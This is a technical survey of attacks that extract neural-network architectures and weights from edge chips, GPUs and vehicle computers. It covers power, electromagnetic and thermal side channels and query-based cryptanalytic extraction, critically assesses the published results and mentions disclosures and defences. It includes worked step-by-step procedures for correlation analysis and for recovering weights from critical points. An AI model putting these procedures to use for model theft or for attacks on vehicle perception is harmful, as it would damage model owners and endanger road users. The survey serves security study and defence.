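In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) developed the layer-by-layer idea into a full attack on Google's Edge TPU. This accelerator performs up to 4 trillion operations a second on about two watts, which would suit a smart camera or a small drone better than a robotaxi.

Networks have too many possible designs for a classifier to be trained in advance on all of them. Each layer has a type and several settings, such as the number and size of its filters, the step by which they move and the function applied to the result. Kurian and colleagues count 5,528 plausible combinations for a single layer. The trace of the second layer also depends on the first layer's settings, which determine how much data the second receives. The classifier would therefore need examples of about 30 million combinations to cover two layers, and covering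 dozens of layers would be infeasible.

TPUXtract avoids the problem by making its examples during the attack:

1. The attacker records one trace of the unknown network.
2. On the same kind of chip, the attacker runs a one-layer network with every plausible combination of settings and records a trace of each. These traces are the templates.
3. A program slides each template along the unknown trace and calculates how well they match at each position. The best match gives the first layer's settings and its position in the trace.
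4. The attacker fixes the first layer, tries every combination for the second, and continues until no signal is left to explain.

The measure of the match is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For a template with values x and an equally long piece of the unknown trace with values y, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if the two curves rise and fall in perfect proportion, and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. On MobileNet V1, for example, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with eight 3 × 3 filters that move two pixels at a time.

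The work now grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of multiplying with each one. Each layer still takes about three hours, most of it spent recording templates. At that rate, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 take three and a half days, and the largest network tested, with 242 layers, takes a month. Kurian and colleagues suggest trying the most likely settings first to save time.

#### What the 99.91 per cent measures

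The researchers tested 18 networks that developers can download for the Edge TPU, including ones that classify images, detect objects and estimate a person's pose. On average, they recovered 99.91 per cent of the layer settings correctly. They recovered 14 of the networks without error, and the mistakes in the others were small. In MobileNet V2, for instance, the attack inferred 963 outputs for a dense layer that has 965.

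TPUXtract recovers a network's layer settings but not its weights. Kurian and colleagues state this among their limitations, but their abstract calls the work a "model extraction attack", which is easy to misread. Press accounts that describe the theft of a whole model are wrong. A thief with only the layer settings can build a network of the same shape, but it will not recognise anything until the thief trains it or obtains the weights some other way.

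The recovered architecture is not quite complete either. Seventeen of the 18 networks contain junctions, where the network adds or joins the outputs of separate layers. The trace shows that there is a junction and that one input comes from the layer just before it, but not where the other input comes from. For additions, the researchers could find the source by setting the weights of candidate layers to zero and looking for a weaker signal. Doing this to a victim's model would require a further attack, which they did not study. The method did not work for joins. In the main tests, they assumed that the attacker would guess the connections correctly. The gap matters but probably does not defeat the attack, because many networks follow familiar connection patterns and a wrong guess does not affect the settings recovered for later layers.

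#### What the attacker needs

The attack requires a laboratory. Kurian and colleagues used a professional probe station with a motorised table, a high-end oscilloscope and a device that starts the recording when it detects a chosen pattern. They also removed the cooling fan and heat sink from the development board. They did not need administrator rights or the network's answers, but they could load their own models onto the board and choose its inputs.

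A locked vehicle computer would not normally allow this, so the attacker would have to record the templates on another copy of the chip, and differences between the two copies or their circuit boards might make the matches less reliable. TPUXtract is strong evidence that an unpublished design does not stay secret on the Edge TPU, but weaker evidence about a car's central computer, where a much larger chip may run several networks at once. The researchers told Google about the weakness. *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI* (Dubey and Aysu, 2025) describes how two of them have since reduced the Edge TPU's leakage by switching between interchangeable versions of a model.

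### Recovering the images themselves

The emissions also depend on the data. When a chip replaces one number with another, the current it draws depends partly on how many bits change, so a bright frame and a dark one can produce slightly different traces on the same network. These differences are much smaller than those between layers, but an attacker can train a model to use them.

*Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026) describes an attack that reconstructed input images from an Edge TPU's emissions. The attacker first learns how known inputs affect the emission traces, a stage called profiling, then uses an image-generating neural network to help turn a new trace into a picture. The attack worked with different network architectures on the same chip. The abstract describes the results as sensitive user data but gives no measure of how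 closely the reconstructed images match the originals. This matters because a generative network can add convincing details that were not in the input, so a picture that clearly shows a pedestrian may still be no use for identifying the person.

Researchers had already recovered inputs from FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Mohammadi and colleagues cite several such attacks, including one carried out remotely on shared cloud hardware. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) describes an attack that uses emissions to predict a private attribute of the input without rebuilding the input.

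Input recovery seems to be a modest threat to vehicles at present, because someone who can hold a probe over the chip can often also tap the camera cable and get the actual frames. The attack would be more useful against a device that encrypts its camera connection and keeps no recordings.

### Reading the chip's own sensors

A program running on the same chip can sometimes use the chip's built-in sensors instead of a probe. Heavy computation uses more power and heats the chip, and the chip may respond by lowering its clock speed. Power use, temperature and clock speed all vary with the network that is running.

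In *DeepTheft*, which focuses on cloud servers, Gao and colleagues used the energy counters in an Intel Xeon processor. They ran the attacking program and the target network in separate containers, a common way of isolating programs on a shared machine. Linux had already blocked ordinary users from reading the counters because of an earlier attack, but a program inside a container could still read them. The researchers reported this to Docker, the maker of the container software, which acknowledged the problem and planned a fix.

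The attack first uses one neural network to divide the energy trace into layers and identify each layer's type. Other networks then work out the layer settings. The number of filters is the hardest setting to determine because it can take so many values, so the attack estimates the layer's total computation and solves the multiplication formula for the number of filters. For the example convolutional layer above, an estimate of 14 million multiplications would give 31 filters. The attack would round this to 32, the correct number, because designers usually choose powers of two.

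Gao and colleagues trained the system on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others. It recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75 per cent accuracy and the layer settings with an F1 score of 99.60 per cent. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false identifications, and 100 per cent is perfect. When they instead used the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary programs could read without a container, the accuracy for the layer sequence was 99.04 per cent.

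These results go well beyond picking from 15 names, because the system had not seen the test architectures before. But most of them belonged to families it had trained on or came from the same random generator, so an unusual design could be harder.

Timing is a bigger obstacle in a car. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 readings a second while each network processed between 64 and 256 images at once, and an average layer lasted about a second. At that rate, a driving network that must finish within 33 milliseconds would provide at most 33 readings across all its layers. An attacker could try to combine readings from many frames, but that would be a different attack. Driving networks also run mainly on accelerators, and a processor's energy counter may not include the energy those accelerators use.

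GPUs have built-in sensors that software can read. According to the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), Arefin and Serwadda identified the architectures of image networks from the power readings in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, without special privileges.

Aaryan and Zhou tested a combination of such readings for their 2026 survey of thermal leakage in autonomous vehicles. They ran eight workloads, four image networks and four processor tasks (including idling), on a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor and an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. A program without special privileges took ten readings a second for 25 seconds at a time, and a classifier correctly identified the workload from these readings in 95.8 per cent of cases. In a separate test, they tried to tell the four image networks apart while another program was using the machine.

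| Task | Readings or conditions | F1 score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight workloads | All readings | 0.958 |
| Eight workloads | Clock frequency only | 0.787 |
| Eight workloads | Temperature only | 0.726 |
| Eight workloads | GPU power only | 0.709 |
| Four networks | No other program running | 0.958 |
| Four networks | Another program using the processor | 0.829 |
| Four networks | Another program using the GPU | 0.582 |

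The last row is probably the most relevant to cars, whose computers often run several networks at once. A score of 0.582 is better than the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing, but it is a poor basis for stealing a design. The four-network test was small, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Aaryan and Zhou tested no automotive chips or production vehicles, and they say their figures do not estimate the risk on the road. Each carmaker decides which programs may read which sensors, and nobody appears to have published an end-to-end test of such an attack on a production car. The attack is plausible because earlier researchers were able to read temperature, power and frequency data on Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, a family also used in cars, but how well it would work in a car is unknown.

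### Why the readings cannot simply be switched off

A chip under heavy load measures its temperature and lowers its voltage and clock speed as the temperature nears a limit. Without this control, the chip could overheat and fail while the car is moving. Running it permanently at a low, fixed speed would reveal less information, but the driving networks might then miss their deadlines.

The infotainment system usually does not need these readings in full detail, but manufacturers often leave them accessible because they help with development and fault diagnosis. Aaryan and Zhou suggest giving full readings to safety software and only coarse or delayed readings to other programs.

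Restricting one type of reading does not help much if the attacker can still access the others. When Aaryan and Zhou added noise to the temperature data, the classifier's score on the eight workloads hardly changed. Removing GPU power lowered it from 0.958 to 0.842, and also rounding the temperatures and taking fewer readings lowered it only to 0.822. They made these changes to the attacker's recorded data, so the tests do not show how a real restriction would affect thermal control.

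A chip would still leak some information even if ordinary programs could not read any of its sensors. Aaryan and Zhou describe an attack called ThermalScope, which times the interrupts (brief pauses in normal work) that a processor triggers when its temperature crosses a threshold. The attack identified neural-network architectures with more than 90 per cent accuracy on Intel-type processors. A manufacturer can block access to temperature readings, but it cannot remove these interrupts without disabling part of the chip's protection against heat.

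## Can the weights be measured while the network runs?

Researchers have recovered some weights from running networks by measuring the emissions of microcontrollers, FPGAs and the Nvidia boards that many drone and robot makers use. On the Nvidia boards, they have recovered weights from at most the first two layers, and under favourable conditions. A 2026 study by some of the same researchers found that deeper layers are much harder to recover, and that the current method probably cannot copy a whole network from a real device.

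Measuring a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions would be most useful against a well-protected computer such as Tesla's HW4. HW4 keeps its decrypted weights out of reach of other programs, but multiplying by those weights still affects both measurements.

### Finding one weight at a time

Correlation analysis comes from research on smartcards, where attackers use it to find secret keys. It also works on neural networks because a chip adds up a layer's products step by step, keeping the running total in a register, a small store inside the processor:

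z(i+1) = w(i) × x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0.

Here x(i) is an input, w(i) is its weight, and z(i) is the total so far. When the chip overwrites the old total with the new one, the signal tends to be stronger when more of the register's bits change. The number of changed bits is the Hamming distance.

An attacker who knows the inputs and the total so far can find the next weight like this:

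1. Record the signal while the chip processes many different inputs.
2. Guess a value for the weight. For each recording, calculate what the new total would be and how many bits would change.
3. Calculate the correlation between these predictions and the measured signals, using the same coefficient r that TPUXtract uses to match layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible value, and keep the one with the highest correlation.
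5. Use this weight to calculate the new total in every run, then go on to the next weight.

The attacker has to make the recordings only once and can then use them for every weight.

Suppose the attacker has found that w(0) is 3 and wants to know whether w(1) is 4, 5 or 6. In the first run, both inputs are 1, so the running total is 3, or 00011 in binary, before w(1) is added. A weight of 4 would make the total 7 (00111), which changes one bit. A weight of 5 would make it 8 (01000) and change three bits, and a weight of 6 would make it 9 (01001) and change two. The table shows four runs with invented measurements.

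| Run | x(0), x(1) | Total so far | Changed bits if w(1) = 4 | Changed bits if w(1) = 5 | Changed bits if w(1) = 6 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 |
| Correlation with the signal | | | −0.61 | 0.98 | −0.42 | |

The weight is clearly 5. The units of the signal do not affect the correlation. Four runs are enough here because the example has very little noise. On a real chip, many other transistors switch at the same time, so an attacker may need from a few hundred to many millions of recordings.

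A simpler prediction uses the number of 1s in the new total, called the Hamming weight, instead of the number of changed bits. This prediction is more accurate when the chip sends a value over a shared connection than when the chip overwrites a register.

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in *CSI NN* (2019). They measured the electromagnetic emissions of microcontrollers running at 20 and 84 MHz, which are slow chips that do their calculations one after another. According to their later summary, *SCA Strikes Back*, the attacker feeds the network known random inputs and needs no access to its training data. The attack revealed the weights, the layers, the number of neurons and the activation functions. Other groups then recovered weights from FPGAs, several of which ran at only about 25 MHz.

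### BarraCUDA: weights from a GPU

GPUs are harder to attack than microcontrollers. They do many calculations at once, so signals from other calculations mask the one the attacker wants, and the timing varies from run to run. Horvath and colleagues presented an attack called BarraCUDA at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. As far as they know, it was the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel.

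The attacker must know the network's architecture, which an attack such as TPUXtract might reveal. The attacker also needs a second board of the same type that will run networks of the attacker's choice. A second Jetson is easy to buy, but a board with a carmaker's own chip would be much harder to get. The attacker must also open the target device, remove its heat sink and place a probe nearby.

Most of the skilled work comes before the correlation analysis. Horvath and colleagues first studied Nvidia's compiled program to learn the order in which it adds up the products. Then, to find when the chip uses each weight, they ran the second board with that weight fixed and again with it changing at random, keeping everything else the same. A statistical test showed when the two sets of recordings differed.

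The older Jetson Nano used 16-bit floating-point weights, a binary form of scientific notation. Between −5 and 5, where most trained weights lie, a 16-bit weight can have about 35,000 different values. Each running total depended on only one new weight per step, so the attacker had to test about 35,000 guesses each time.

The newer Orin Nano used 8-bit weights. Each weight has only 256 possible values, but the chip's instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all the products to the total at once, so an attacker may have to guess four weights together, from 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Horvath and colleagues avoided this in the first convolutional layer by using a network with one input channel, as for black-and-white images, so that each step involved only one weight. In a separate test on a dense layer, they set three of every four inputs to zero so that only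 one of the four weights had an effect. The attack on 8-bit weights therefore generally requires chosen inputs.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
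| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Weights and biases listed as extracted | 9,564 | 316 |

The target was EfficientNet-B0, a real image network, but with random weights instead of trained ones. The last row comes from the paper's summary of results. The main text describes extracting one filter from each of the first two layers, which would be far fewer than 9,564 weights, so that figure warrants some caution.

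Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommends that users prevent physical access to the device. The advice is sensible for a factory robot, but a carmaker cannot follow it when the attacker owns the car.

### How long a whole network would take

The first layer of EfficientNet-B0 has 864 weights. Analysing them one after another, at six minutes each, takes about 86 hours. A network with five million weights would take about 57 years.

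Parallel computing greatly reduces these times. The 864 weights are split among 32 filters of 27 weights each. The attacker has to work through a filter's weights in order, because each total depends on the one before, but different filters can run on different processors. With 32 processors working at the same rate, the first layer takes under three hours. If the five million weights could be divided evenly among 1,000 processors, they would take about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

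Recording would also be feasible for someone with the computer on a bench. At 30 frames a second, a driving network processes three million frames in 28 hours and 20 million in under eight days. But traces from a car's computer might be noisier because it may run several networks at once. Horvath and colleagues expect this to matter less on small GPUs, where one network can occupy most of the chip.

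These estimates assume that a weight in the fortieth layer is no harder to find than one in the first, which is wrong for floating-point networks. Horvath and colleagues thought that deeper layers should not need more traces, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. Three of them, Horvath, Batina and Yarom, later helped to show that deeper layers in floating-point networks do need more.

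### Kraken and the signal at one metre

BarraCUDA measured a GPU's general-purpose cores. Larger networks mostly use tensor cores, separate units that multiply whole blocks of numbers and do even more work in parallel. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) exploited this parallelism to attack the tensor cores of an Orin Nano.

A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads. In the network that Kraken attacked, each group multiplied the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs at the same time. BarraCUDA predicted the bit changes in one thread and treated all the others as noise. Kraken predicts the changes for all 16 sums and adds them up, which turns some of that noise into signal. It also combines measurements from different moments in the same trace, since a convolutional layer uses each weight many times per picture.

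Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. As in the BarraCUDA attack on dense layers, they set three of every four inputs to zero. The paper gives the average number of traces as both 300,000 and 100,000. For one weight, combining three measurements reduced the number to just over 10,000. BarraCUDA already averaged about 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, so the paper overstates the progress by comparing its figures with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA needed. The more important advance is that the attack works on tensor cores, which also ran about 50% faster than the cores in the earlier test.

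*Kraken* also describes an experiment using a desktop graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, and a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. With an antenna 100 centimetres away and a pane of glass in between, the researchers still found traces of the weights in the signal. But they assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in each sum and tried to find only the last, which left 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct weight ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third.

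That is well above chance, but Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak at this distance is not yet practical and that metal shielding would solve the problem. No published method lets an attacker read a car's weights from the next parking space.

Developers often adapt a public model with a technique called LoRA, which adds a relatively small set of new weights. *Kraken* suggests that an attacker who recognises the public model needs to recover only these additions, which could make some models much easier to steal. If a vehicle maker adapts a public model this way, the total number of weights is a poor guide to how much work a thief faces.

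### One exact weight from a microcontroller

Earlier attacks on 32-bit floating-point weights often recovered only some of the digits. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight on an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller.

Unlike in ordinary correlation analysis, the researchers first learned what the chip's signals look like. They made 50,000 recordings with 500 different sets of random weights, grouped the recordings by the number of 1s in the product of the first weight and its input, and calculated the average signal for each group. To attack an unknown weight, they made new recordings and calculated how likely those recordings would be if each candidate value were correct.

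Testing every possible 32-bit number would take too long, so the search has three stages:

1. Test 40,001 values between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.0001, using only the first digits of each product. Keep the six best.
2. Search more finely around those six, using more digits, and keep the best one.
3. Test the exact 32-bit numbers around it, along with values that are two, four, eight or more times larger or smaller, with either sign.

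The third stage includes these multiples because doubling a floating-point number changes only its exponent. When the true weight was 1.43, the six final candidates included half of it (0.715) and a quarter of it (0.3575). The complete attack succeeded in 99 of 100 repetitions with 171 traces, and in all 100 with 263 or more.

This is impressive for a single weight, but the chip was an easy target. It ran at 7.37 MHz, less than a hundredth of the speed of the Jetson Nano's GPU, and computed each floating-point product with a series of simple integer instructions. The network had only 67 weights. Fillo and colleagues attacked only the first, with one true value, and used the same board for learning and for the attack. They have not yet tested whether the learned signals work on another board or in deeper layers.

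### Why deep layers are harder

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested the assumption that an attacker who can recover a few weights can continue through the whole network. They simulated the attack with a perfect probe, so each trace contained the exact number of changed bits at every step, with no noise. If the attack needs many traces even under these conditions, better measuring equipment will not remove that need.

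Qaiss and colleagues know of no earlier attack that recovered all layers of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device. Mohammadi and colleagues say that an attack called NNLeak extracted full models from an AI accelerator by measuring its power use. Both statements can be true if the models NNLeak extracted were small or untrained.

#### Rounding hides the differences between guesses

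A 16-bit floating-point number has about three significant decimal digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.0078.

Suppose the attacker wants to tell a weight of 0.5 from the next value up, about 0.5005, and the input is 0.5. The products are 0.25 and about 0.2502. If this is the first step of the sum, the chip stores a different number for each weight, and the bit changes can differ. If the total is already 8, the exact results would be 8.25 and about 8.2502, but the chip rounds both to 8.25, so the attacker would predict exactly the same signal for either weight.

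Totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products. Qaiss and colleagues compared the correct weights with their closest neighbours in an eight-layer network. At the first position in a sum, the two values gave the same total in about 25 per cent of runs. This rose to about 50 per cent at the second position and approached 100 per cent late in long sums. Without noise, the attacker needs only one run in which the predictions differ, but may have to record a great many runs to find it.

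Ciphers such as AES, the standard for encrypting files and messages, are designed so that a small change to the key soon changes the result completely. This protects the message, but it helps an attacker who can measure the chip, because wrong guesses look very different from the correct one. In a neural network, a tiny change to one weight usually has little effect, so a guess that is slightly wrong looks much like the correct one.

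#### Deeper layers see less varied data

Correlation analysis also needs inputs that vary. A network that recognises pedestrians has to give the same answer for thousands of very different pictures, so it discards differences between them along the way. In the deeper layers, many inputs take only a few distinct values, and many are zero because the previous layer replaced its negative results with zero. A weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the total, whatever its value.

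The choice of pictures matters for the same reason. In the simulation, random pixels led to more errors than real photographs in nearly every layer. Earlier attacks, including BarraCUDA, used random inputs. An attacker with ordinary camera footage would therefore have better inputs than those attacks used, at least when the attack only requires knowing the inputs.

Tests on untrained networks can also be misleading. When Qaiss and colleagues chose weights at random between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, the totals became too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on. When they used another common method of choosing starting weights, the values shrank towards zero. The attack failed completely on both untrained networks from the fourth or fifth layer on. It got much further on a trained network, so trained networks are easier to attack in this respect, though still hard.

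#### The number of traces

Even with 150,000 perfect traces, Qaiss and colleagues could not recover every weight in the eight-layer network exactly. For the comparison below, they set the easier goal of making a copy that classifies pictures as accurately as the original, while the AES figure is for recovering the exact key.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
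| AES | First step only | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

A network's depth matters much more than its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but 200,000 traces were not enough for ResNet-18, and the attack failed in its second-to-last layer. That attempt took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are limited evidence for this, but the layers of VGG-11 show the same pattern: 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

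Qaiss and colleagues had to improve the attack to get even these results. Earlier attacks always measured a filter at one fixed place in the image, but they chose the place where the inputs varied most for each weight. This method worked on VGG-11, whereas the older one failed with 40,000 traces. They left out the settings that rescale the data between layers, which a real attacker would also need, so a real attack would be somewhat harder.

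#### What happens with realistic noise

Small amounts of noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network about a hundredfold. When the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bits, about 200,000 traces were enough for a working copy. At 8 bits, the attack needed 400,000, and at 16 bits, 800,000 were not enough.

Real noise appears to be far greater. Qaiss and colleagues could not calculate the noise directly from the BarraCUDA data, so they recreated that experiment in their simulation and increased the noise until the results matched. The best match had a standard deviation of 850 bits, whereas a 16-bit register can change by at most 16 bits.

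A rough calculation shows how an attack can still work under these conditions. If each of the 16 bits has an even chance of changing, the signal has a standard deviation of 2 bits, and the correct guess has a correlation of about 2 ÷ 850, or 0.0024. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of 1 ÷ √n for n traces, or 0.0003 for the 12.24 million traces in this test. The correct guess is therefore easy to distinguish from chance, but much harder to distinguish from a nearly correct guess that predicts almost the same bit changes.

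According to Qaiss and colleagues, the original BarraCUDA experiment also had an advantage that a thief would lack, because it used the true values of all earlier weights and inputs when it looked for the next weight. A mistake therefore could not affect later steps. They ran the simulation once with this help and random weights, and once without it, using a trained EfficientNet-B0 and realistic pictures.

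| Simulated attack with 12.24 million traces | First-layer weights recovered exactly | Second-layer weights recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, true earlier values supplied | 85.76% of 864 | 76.39% of 288 |
| Trained weights, attacker's own earlier results | 33.9% of 864 | 1.74% of 288 |

The last figure corresponds to five weights. The second test changed several conditions at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the trained weights and how much from accumulated mistakes. The estimate of 850 is also indirect, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 50 to reach the level at which 800,000 traces failed on the small network. Kraken's better predictions should help, as would more traces, but neither is likely to close a gap of that size for a deep floating-point network.

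BarraCUDA still shows that these GPUs leak information about a network's weights. The newer results cast doubt on whether an attacker could use that leak to steal the network, which BarraCUDA had treated as mainly a matter of computing power.

### Approximate and partial copies

A thief usually does not need the exact weights. With perfect measurements, Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 traces to copy the eight-layer network. Some of the copied weights were slightly wrong, but the copy matched the original's accuracy of 84.45 per cent. They needed 20,000 traces when they predicted the Hamming weight instead of the Hamming distance.

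The approximate copy works because many small errors in its weights disappear during the computation. Rounding, which prevents an exact copy, also removes some of these errors. Others disappear when a layer replaces negative numbers with zero, since −0.31 and −0.30 both become zero. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the running total returned to its correct value within a few steps in more than 80 per cent of cases.

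A more serious error is to recover every weight in a filter with the wrong sign. This can happen when all the filter's inputs are positive or zero, because reversing the signs then produces almost the same signal, with a correlation above 0.998 between the two predictions. In the final layer, this error can make the copy get one whole category wrong. The attacker can detect it with a few labelled pictures and reverse the signs again. In deeper networks, the error shows up in the next layer, where none of the weights fit well until the attacker corrects the signs.

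The approximate copies were also good enough to prepare attacks through the model's input. Small image changes that fooled a copy fooled the original about as often as changes computed from an exact replica. This again took 5,000 noise-free traces, or 20,000 with the simpler prediction.

If the attack fails partway through the network, the attacker can tell, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. The layers recovered before that point are still useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept them, reset the rest and trained the network on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, and the better the copy worked for attacks on the original. Such a copy is a more realistic goal for a thief than an exact replica.

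An attacker who recovers only a third of the first layer cannot achieve even this more modest goal at BarraCUDA's estimated noise level. The results on approximate and partial copies all come from simulations with no noise or far less than BarraCUDA's estimate, and nobody has yet produced such a copy of a trained network by measuring a Jetson.

### The open question of 8-bit models

Qaiss and colleagues simulated only 16-bit floating-point networks. They say integer models may be easier to attack and leave the question to future work. This is a large gap for vehicles because their makers often use 8-bit weights.

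The attack is likely to be easier on 8-bit integers, mainly because they avoid the rounding problem. The Orin Nano adds their products in a 32-bit register, which holds the exact total. If the input is 3, raising the weight by one always raises the total by 3, however large the total is. Each weight also has only 256 candidates, instead of about 35,000.

Some weights are still hard to tell apart, especially at the first step. When the total starts from zero, a weight and its double can produce the same number of bit changes. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and 10 is 1010, so both contain two 1s. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues suggest recovering the first two weights together to avoid this problem.

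The bigger obstacle is the instruction that adds four products at once. A colour camera has three channels, so the first layer of a driving network would normally involve three unknown weights per step, with about 16.8 million possible combinations. An attacker who controls the frames can switch off two of the colours and find the weights one at a time. Deeper layers involve four weights per step, and the attacker cannot set the inputs to those layers directly. Tensor cores can combine up to 16 weights in one result, although the layer that Kraken attacked used only four.

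Horvath and colleagues propose two ways to isolate weights in deeper layers. The attacker could record many more runs and keep only those in which the unwanted inputs happen to be zero, or compute images that make them zero. They have not shown that either works in practice. The many zeros in deep layers, which make floating-point weights hard to find, could help here, as long as the input to the target weight still varies.

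Biases are also hard to recover. On the Orin Nano, they are 32-bit floating-point numbers even when the weights are 8-bit integers, and the BarraCUDA researchers lacked the resources to test four billion candidates for each. Fillo and colleagues' staged search might reduce the number of candidates, but they have tried it only on a weight in a much simpler chip.

There is evidence that an attacker who chooses the inputs to a network on a Jetson can recover 8-bit weights from its first layer, but there is not yet good evidence on whether this is possible for the later layers of a trained network. Repeating the noise-free simulation with 8-bit weights would show whether depth is as great an obstacle to recovering them, without any measurements on a real board.

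## What is a stolen or imitated model good for?

A stolen model can save a rival years of development, and it lets an attacker search for the network's mistakes in private. Neither purpose requires a perfect copy. Attacks on the road don't always require theft, because researchers have often fooled vehicle perception without the target's weights. A good copy mainly seems to make such attacks more reliable.

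### Four kinds of copy

An exact copy has the same weights as the original, bit for bit. A thief who reads the decrypted model file gets one.

A functionally equivalent copy gives practically the same answers but may have different weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, define this with two small numbers, ε and δ. The copy's outputs may differ from the original's by at most ε, except on a share δ of the inputs.

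A surrogate can be about as accurate as the original model without giving the same answers. If each labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly but they make their mistakes on different pictures, they agree on only 80. Researchers call this rate of agreement fidelity, to distinguish it from accuracy.

A partial copy contains some of the original's layers, or some of the bits of its weights. The thief has to fill in the rest by training.

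| Kind of copy | What matches the original | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every weight | Resale, reuse on the same hardware, finding weaknesses, white-box attacks |
| Functionally equivalent | Almost every answer | The same, after some work to make it run |
| Surrogate of similar accuracy | The success rate | A rival product; attacks that may or may not work on the original |
| Partial | Some layers or bits | A head start in training a rival model; a better surrogate |

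A reseller might prefer a functionally equivalent copy to an exact one, because the theft would be harder to prove. Most image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative results with zero. Doubling all the weights and the bias that lead into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's answers unchanged, and so does reordering the units in a layer. A thief could therefore sell a file that has hardly any numbers in common with the original.

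Someone looking for a model's weaknesses needs a high-fidelity copy, meaning one that makes the same mistakes as the original. A copy that is just as accurate as the original may make different mistakes, so it may not reveal the situations in which a car overlooks cyclists.

### How answers reveal weights

An attacker can recover weights without opening the device, at least for small networks. The method relies on the ReLU. As one input rises steadily, the output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate until some neuron (one of the network's sums, together with its ReLU) switches on or off, and then the rate changes. The switch happens at a critical point, an input at which the neuron's sum is exactly zero.

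Suppose a neuron computes 2x + 4y − 3, and the network multiplies the result by 5 if it is positive. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers can proceed like this:

1. Hold y at 0.25 and raise x. The slope of the output changes at x = 1, so this is a critical point.
2. Measure the change in slope in the x direction. It is 10, or 5 × 2.
3. Measure the change in the y direction at the same point. It is 20, or 5 × 4. The weight of y is therefore twice the weight of x.
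4. Call the weights 1 and 2. The sum must be zero at the critical point, so 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + bias = 0, and the bias is −1.5.

The attacker now has 1, 2 and −1.5, which are half the true numbers. The factor does not matter because the next layer can make up for it. The sign does matter, but a neuron active on the other side of the critical point would produce the same change in slope, so the attacker has to find out separately which side the neuron is active on. Once the first layer is complete, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

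Carlini and colleagues used this method to copy a network with 100,480 weights and biases that recognises handwritten digits. The attack took about three million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

The attacker has to know the network's architecture, be able to feed it any input, and see its raw output as a 64-bit number. An ordinary car owner sees, at most, the objects shown on the car's screen.

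### Copying a network that gives only labels

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for raw outputs. The attacker sees only the winning label, such as "dog" or "car". They can't see the slope, but they can still find the boundary where one label changes to the other. This boundary is flat until it meets a critical point, where it usually bends. The attacker follows the boundary and collects the bends, which give the same kind of equations as before.

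The researchers tested the method on a network with 935,370 weights and biases that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The network had 832 neurons in its hidden layers (those between input and output), while previous label-only attacks had handled only four. Recovering the weights without their signs took about 16 hours on a 256-core computer, and the researchers estimated that recovering the signs would take another 8.5 hours.

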